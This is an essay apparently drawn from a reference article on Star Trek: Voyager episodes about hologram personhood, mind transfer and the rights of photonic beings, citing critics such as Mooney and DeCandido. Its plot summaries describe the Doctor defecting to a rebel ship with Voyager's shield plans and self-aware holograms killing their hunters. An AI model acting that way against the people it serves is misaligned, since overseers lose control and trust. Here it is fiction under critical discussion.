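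"Body and Soul" is the only example under Grech's heading "Machine mind to human", and it suits his argument very well. The Doctor is already software, and moving software between machines is ordinary. He moves into Seven and back three times with his memories and conceit intact. While he is in Seven, one body contains two people who want different things, which is hard to explain if a person simply is a body. This is the reverse of the vow that Tuvok and the hologram of his wife recite in the subplot, which ends "Two bodies, one mind".

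The Doctor's survival through his journeys suggests that the same mind can run on different machines. Many philosophers who reject dualism accept this, including functionalists, who hold that what makes something a mind is how it works and not what it is made of. Descartes made the stronger claim that a mind could exist with no physical thing to support it. The Doctor's survival doesn't support that claim, because he always needs hardware, and the Lokirrim can kill him by breaking up his program.

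Organic minds don't transfer nearly so well, even in Grech's own examples. In "The Schizoid Man", a dying scientist takes over the body of the android Data and then moves into the ship's computer, where Captain Picard finds "knowledge but no consciousness". In "Life Support", a man functions almost normally after a doctor replaces half his brain with a machine, but the doctor refuses to replace the other half because "the spark of life will be gone". Pel's patterns also decay outside her brain. Whether a mind in Star Trek can survive without its brain seems to depend on what the plot requires.

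Grech contrasts all this with the views of the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles objects that people who separate mind from body treat information as what matters and the material that carries it as an afterthought. She turns "Descartes upside down", in her phrase, by arguing that the body comes first and that its interactions with its surroundings set the limits within which a mind can think. Grech says *Star Trek's* stories ignore such warnings.

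This one ignores them less than most. The Doctor's program is supposed to be in Seven's implants, yet the alcohol in her blood makes him slur and boast, and a massage unexpectedly arouses him. Another of Mooney's readers complained that he climbs inside Seven as if she were "some sort of meat vehicle". That is a fair description of how he treats her, but unlike a vehicle, her body does part of his thinking. When he moves back to the emitter, he is lucid, while she is still drunk and ill.

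A dualist could accept all of this. Descartes denied that the mind sits in the body like a sailor in a ship, and thought that mind and body constantly affect each other. Seven's body doesn't give the Doctor a new character. He was already excitable and had already fallen in love before he entered it. Her body does give him a taste for food and wine. He keeps that taste, but not the drunkenness, when he returns to the emitter, where he can only listen while Seven eats.

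## Which holograms the series treats as persons

In "Body and Soul", Seven hides the Doctor in her body, and Captain Janeway holds up a rescue because he asks her to. Tom Paris makes a hologram of Tuvok's wife, T'Pel, for Tuvok to have sex with, and Janeway has it switched off to placate a stranger. The crew plainly regard the Doctor as a person and the copy of T'Pel as equipment. They may be right about both, but nobody in the episode explains how they can tell which holograms are persons.

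### The copy of T'Pel

Tuvok at first refuses to use the holodeck because he is married. "It's the holodeck, Tuvok. It doesn't count," Paris tells him. Tuvok asks whether Paris says that to his own wife, and Paris admits that he doesn't. Paris then suggests a replica of Tuvok's wife, T'Pel, arguing that Tuvok can't break his vows with a hologram of the woman he made them to. Paris needs this second argument only because Tuvok rejects the first, which would have allowed any hologram.

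Tuvok and Paris think only about Tuvok's fidelity. The hologram of Tuvok's wife tells him, "To you, my husband, I consecrate all that I am," and neither man wonders whether the hologram is someone who could mean it. According to Memory Alpha's *Body and Soul (episode)*, first officer Chakotay ends the program from a console on the bridge. Tuvok later returns to it and recovers, then tells Paris that the hologram could never replace his real wife.

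The crew could still be right to distinguish the Doctor from the T'Pel program. The computer has only just built that program from photographs, and it may have no inner life. The Doctor remembers more than six years aboard Voyager, argues with everybody and begs for help when his program starts to break up. The crew's friendship with him explains why they take risks for him, but it can't be what gives him a right to live, or the Lokirrim would do no wrong in destroying a hologram who had no friends. His long running time matters only because of what he became during it. Self-awareness is a more plausible basis for that right, but no one checks the T'Pel program for it, and when Kim defends the Doctor to the Lokirrim, he cites the Doctor's position as chief medical officer rather than his self-awareness.

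The Doctor shows no kinship with such programs. In the third-season episode "Blood Fever", he created a holographic mate for Vorik, a young Vulcan with pon farr, and prescribed it as he would a drug. Vorik claimed the treatment had worked beautifully, but he was faking, according to the Tor.com recap *Blood Fever* (2020). Mooney wonders why the same treatment should work on Tuvok, and suggests that an older Vulcan may control his impulses better.

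Mooney also objects that nobody can ask the real T'Pel, who is on the far side of the galaxy, whether she minds being copied. This objection applies even if the hologram is not a person. *Star Trek* had already treated copying someone without her consent as wrong in "Meridian", a *Deep Space Nine* episode in which a bar owner tries to copy a woman for a customer's pleasure. T'Pel would probably agree, as Mooney grants, since pon farr can kill and the copy might save her husband, but Paris and Tuvok never mention her consent.

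Janeway had been just as casual. In the sixth-season episode "Fair Haven", she altered a holographic villager, Michael Sullivan, to suit her as a lover. Mooney complains that she gave no real thought to his emotional needs. She could have tried to find out whether he had any before she altered him.

### What Janeway did to the Doctor's memory

The Doctor's standing was less secure than his friends' loyalty suggests. In "Latent Image", from the fifth season, he finds that somebody has deleted pictures from his holographic camera. Seven reconstructs some of them, and they show him with an ensign he doesn't recognise. She then discovers that he still has his memories of that period but can't reach them. When she removes the block, he remembers a surprise birthday party for Ensign Ahni Jetal, then a shuttle mission on which attackers injured both Jetal and Kim.

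The Doctor had time to save only one of two patients, Kim and Jetal. He chose Kim, Jetal died, and he broke down because he could not justify the choice. Janeway responded by having his memories blocked without his consent. When he learns the truth, he begins to break down again, and Torres, the chief engineer, is ready to rewrite him a second time. Janeway relents and lets him work through it.

Janeway had a practical reason for her first decision, to erase the Doctor's memories, since Voyager could hardly manage with its only doctor incapacitated. But a human doctor who collapsed from guilt would have been just as hard to replace, and she would not have secretly erased his memory of the patient. Mooney concludes that she did not see the Doctor as a person, which fits her first decision better than her second. The episode also makes it hard to treat memory as the crew's test of personhood,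 because they had felt free to edit the Doctor's memories.

### Iden and the hunted holograms

UPN broadcast the feature-length "Flesh and Blood" on 29 November 2000, two weeks after "Body and Soul", though it was filmed first. Three years earlier in the story, Janeway had given holodeck technology to the Hirogen, a species of hunters, so that they could hunt simulated prey instead of living people. The Hirogen found the prey too easy, so their engineer Donik made the holograms self-aware, able to learn from each hunt and able to feel pain. Kejal, a hologram in the form of a Cardassian woman, tells the Doctor that "there's no satisfaction in hunting something that doesn't suffer when you kill it."

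The holograms eventually killed their hunters, including 43 at one station, and escaped in a ship under a leader called Iden. They want a planet of their own and want other holograms to join them. They are self-aware, have memories and are loyal to one another, so by any likely test they have as good a claim to personhood as the Doctor.

Janeway refuses the holograms technical help and offers to switch them off, store them aboard Voyager and look for a suitable world. "You wouldn't even be considering this if they were flesh and blood!" the Doctor tells her. In *Flesh and Blood*, DeCandido (2021) is glad that the Doctor doesn't let her dodge an argument about holographic rights, but objects to her willingness to deactivate people against their will. TrekToday's *Beyond the Subroutines* suggests she is willing because she thinks of them as offshoots of her own mistake. Biller, the showrunner,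 had framed the story in much the same way. In an interview that Mooney quotes, he said Janeway has to ask whether she gave the Hirogen "guns" or "a database", a question in which the holograms are dangerous goods either way.

Janeway has some excuse, because more Hirogen ships are on their way and a hologram stored in Voyager's computer would at least be out of their reach. But Iden has no reason to trust a captain who has been helping the Hirogen hunt him. When he refuses, she tries to deactivate his people by force.

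Iden asks the Doctor about his own position in an exchange that TV Tropes transcribes. The Doctor doesn't have his own quarters, and when Iden asks whether he can come and go as he pleases, he answers, "For the most part." When Iden asks whether the crew deactivate him when they don't need him, the Doctor avoids the question and insists that he has their respect and admiration. Jaryn said something similar about Emmik, her family's photonic servant, but here the Doctor, who is in the servant's position, says it about himself. He then defects to Iden's ship with the plans of Voyager's shields, so the questions evidently bothered him.

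### The Nuu'Bari holograms

Iden next attacks a Nuu'Bari mining ship. He takes its three holograms aboard and destroys the ship, killing its two crew members. Torres, whom he has kidnapped, examines the holograms and finds they have "about forty rudimentary subroutines". She tells him, "You killed two living beings to liberate mindless machines." When she adds that nobody could upgrade them into anything more, Iden accuses her of prejudice, according to Memory Alpha.

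The story comes closest to a test of personhood when Torres looks at how a program works and asks whether it could support a mind. This is a much better method than detecting photons, and nobody had applied it to the T'Pel program. A reader commenting on DeCandido's review explains why a method like this is needed. He says "holographic rights" makes no more sense than "vertebrate rights", because only some vertebrates and some holograms can think. He adds that any such mind belongs to an artificial intelligence in a computer, and the hologram is just its means of dealing with the outside world.

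Mooney thinks the scene is meant to discredit Iden. In his view, it clears the Hirogen and the Lokirrim of blame by suggesting that nobody could be expected to tell simple holograms from self-aware ones, and that the existence of the simple ones excuses enslaving the others. He is probably right about the writers' purpose, since Iden gains little from the attack and the trader he kills is notably polite. But the scene doesn't support the excuse, because Torres can tell the difference and the Hirogen knew what they had, since they had ordered it. The Lokirrim are also at fault, because they assume every photonic is an insurgent and are ready to kill without checking, as Iden is when he assumes every photonic is a captive.

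Both critics dislike Iden's later turn, when he declares himself the founder of a new faith and sets out to massacre the Hirogen. Bryan Fuller, who wrote the first half, credited Biller with the idea of a "Castro situation", in which a leader starts with good intentions and his ego gets in the way. DeCandido calls the change "a narrative cheat" that makes the Doctor's choice easier and the arguments weaker. Mooney adds that *Voyager* had done something similar in "Revulsion", where a hologram murdered the crew who had abused him. After the Lokirrim war and Iden, it was beginning to look as though a hologram who became self-aware would sooner or later turn violent. Kejal, who is as self-aware as Iden, is an exception, because she switches off the holograms on her own side to stop the massacre.

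The Doctor kills Iden to save a Hirogen, returns to Voyager and offers to give up his mobile emitter as a punishment. Janeway declines, telling him that perhaps he is now as capable of error as anyone organic. DeCandido points out, however, that Paris got a month in a cell and a demotion for an offence no worse than the Doctor's. TV Tropes goes further and argues that letting the Doctor off makes sense only if he is a machine that can't be held responsible for its actions. Janeway's words suggest the opposite, but if she had treated him as she treated Paris, he would have lost the emitter for a while.

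### The Lokirrim after "Body and Soul"

"Flesh and Blood" also briefly mentions the Lokirrim, though critics disagree about which character does so. DeCandido says that Iden names them among several species with holographic servants. Mooney attributes the mention to the Doctor, who had met some Lokirrim. If DeCandido is right, other holograms in the region had heard of the Lokirrim's servants, and perhaps of the Lokirrim war.

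Memory Beta says that the Lokirrim photonics' revolt inspired Iden to fight the Hirogen. It cites the episode, but neither critic describes this, and in Memory Alpha's account the same hunter had killed Iden repeatedly, which was motive enough. The influence is chronologically possible, since the role-playing game's history puts the uprising well before Donik created Iden.

*The Delta Quadrant Sourcebook, Revisited*, a page by Modiphius, which publishes the game *Star Trek Adventures*, lists the Lokirrim alongside much better-known species such as the Vidiians. According to BreezeWiki, the sourcebook names their homeworld Lokirr.

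### "Author, Author" and the other EMHs

The Doctor came back from Iden's ship interested in the rights of holograms, and in an April 2001 episode he pursued the issue in a legal case. In a 1999 book that Mooney quotes, the scholar Michele Barrett had written that she expected an episode in which the hologram's claims to sentience, "and hence rights", would get a hearing.

In "Author, Author", the Doctor writes an interactive novel, *Photons Be Free*, in which the player is a holographic doctor on a ship whose crew despise him. The player has to carry a mobile emitter the size of a backpack. The Doctor tells Torres he wanted people to feel the burden of a device that constantly reminds him he is different. The novel's captain dismisses her doctor as "a piece of technology" without rights. Voyager's crew recognise themselves in the novel and are offended, and the Doctor assures Janeway that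 he doesn't feel oppressed.

The Doctor said he wrote it because of how other holograms were treated. He had learned that Starfleet had reassigned the other EMHs of his model, the Mark 1, to scrubbing and mining, as DeCandido recounts. They began as the same program as the Doctor, but Starfleet judged them failures as physicians.

The case begins as a dispute over the manuscript of the Doctor's novel. He agrees to revise it to spare the crew, but his publisher, Broht, releases the first draft anyway and argues that he doesn't need the Doctor's permission, because holograms have no rights under Federation law. Tuvok suggests replying that if the Doctor can't control his own work, he could never have signed a contract, so the contract is void. Paris reasonably objects, since the Doctor would win by agreeing that he is not a person.

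The arbitrator leaves the Doctor's personhood undecided, saying he is "not prepared to rule that the Doctor is a person under the law". He does find that the Doctor is "no ordinary hologram", and extends the legal definition of an artist to include him. This gives the Doctor control of his novel but doesn't help holograms who haven't written anything.

Mooney compares this with "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation* in which Starfleet tries to have the android officer Data dismantled for study. He thinks both judges avoid the question in exactly the same way. Both do avoid it, but Data gains more from his ruling. His judge doesn't know whether he has a soul and decides that he must be free to explore the question himself, so he can refuse to be dismantled. The Doctor's arbitrator is just as unsure what the Doctor is, but gives him only an author's rights.

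In the last scene, set four months later, a group of Mark 1 EMHs work in a dilithium processing facility, and one recommends *Photons Be Free* to another as "provocative". Mooney calls the episode a depiction of the Federation as a slave-holding state. He argues that *Voyager* had always attributed the Doctor's personhood to the crew leaving him running, and that if this is how a hologram becomes a person, leaving these EMHs running indefinitely is monstrous. The scene supports him, because these holograms read a novel and pass it on to each other, which the Nuu'Bari holograms could not have done.

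### A photonic cadet

*Star Trek: Starfleet Academy*, a series that began in January 2026, picks up the Doctor's story some eight centuries later. Robert Picardo again plays the Doctor, who is now on the Academy's staff. One of the cadets is SAM, a young photonic played by Kerrice Brooks. The Lokirrim used "photonic" for the beings they targeted, but here it is an ordinary description of a student. SAM's place at the Academy also recognizes her more plainly than the arbitrator was willing to recognize the Doctor, because a cadet is training to become an officer. The Doctor did a chief medical officer's work aboard Voyager for seven years without holding a rank.
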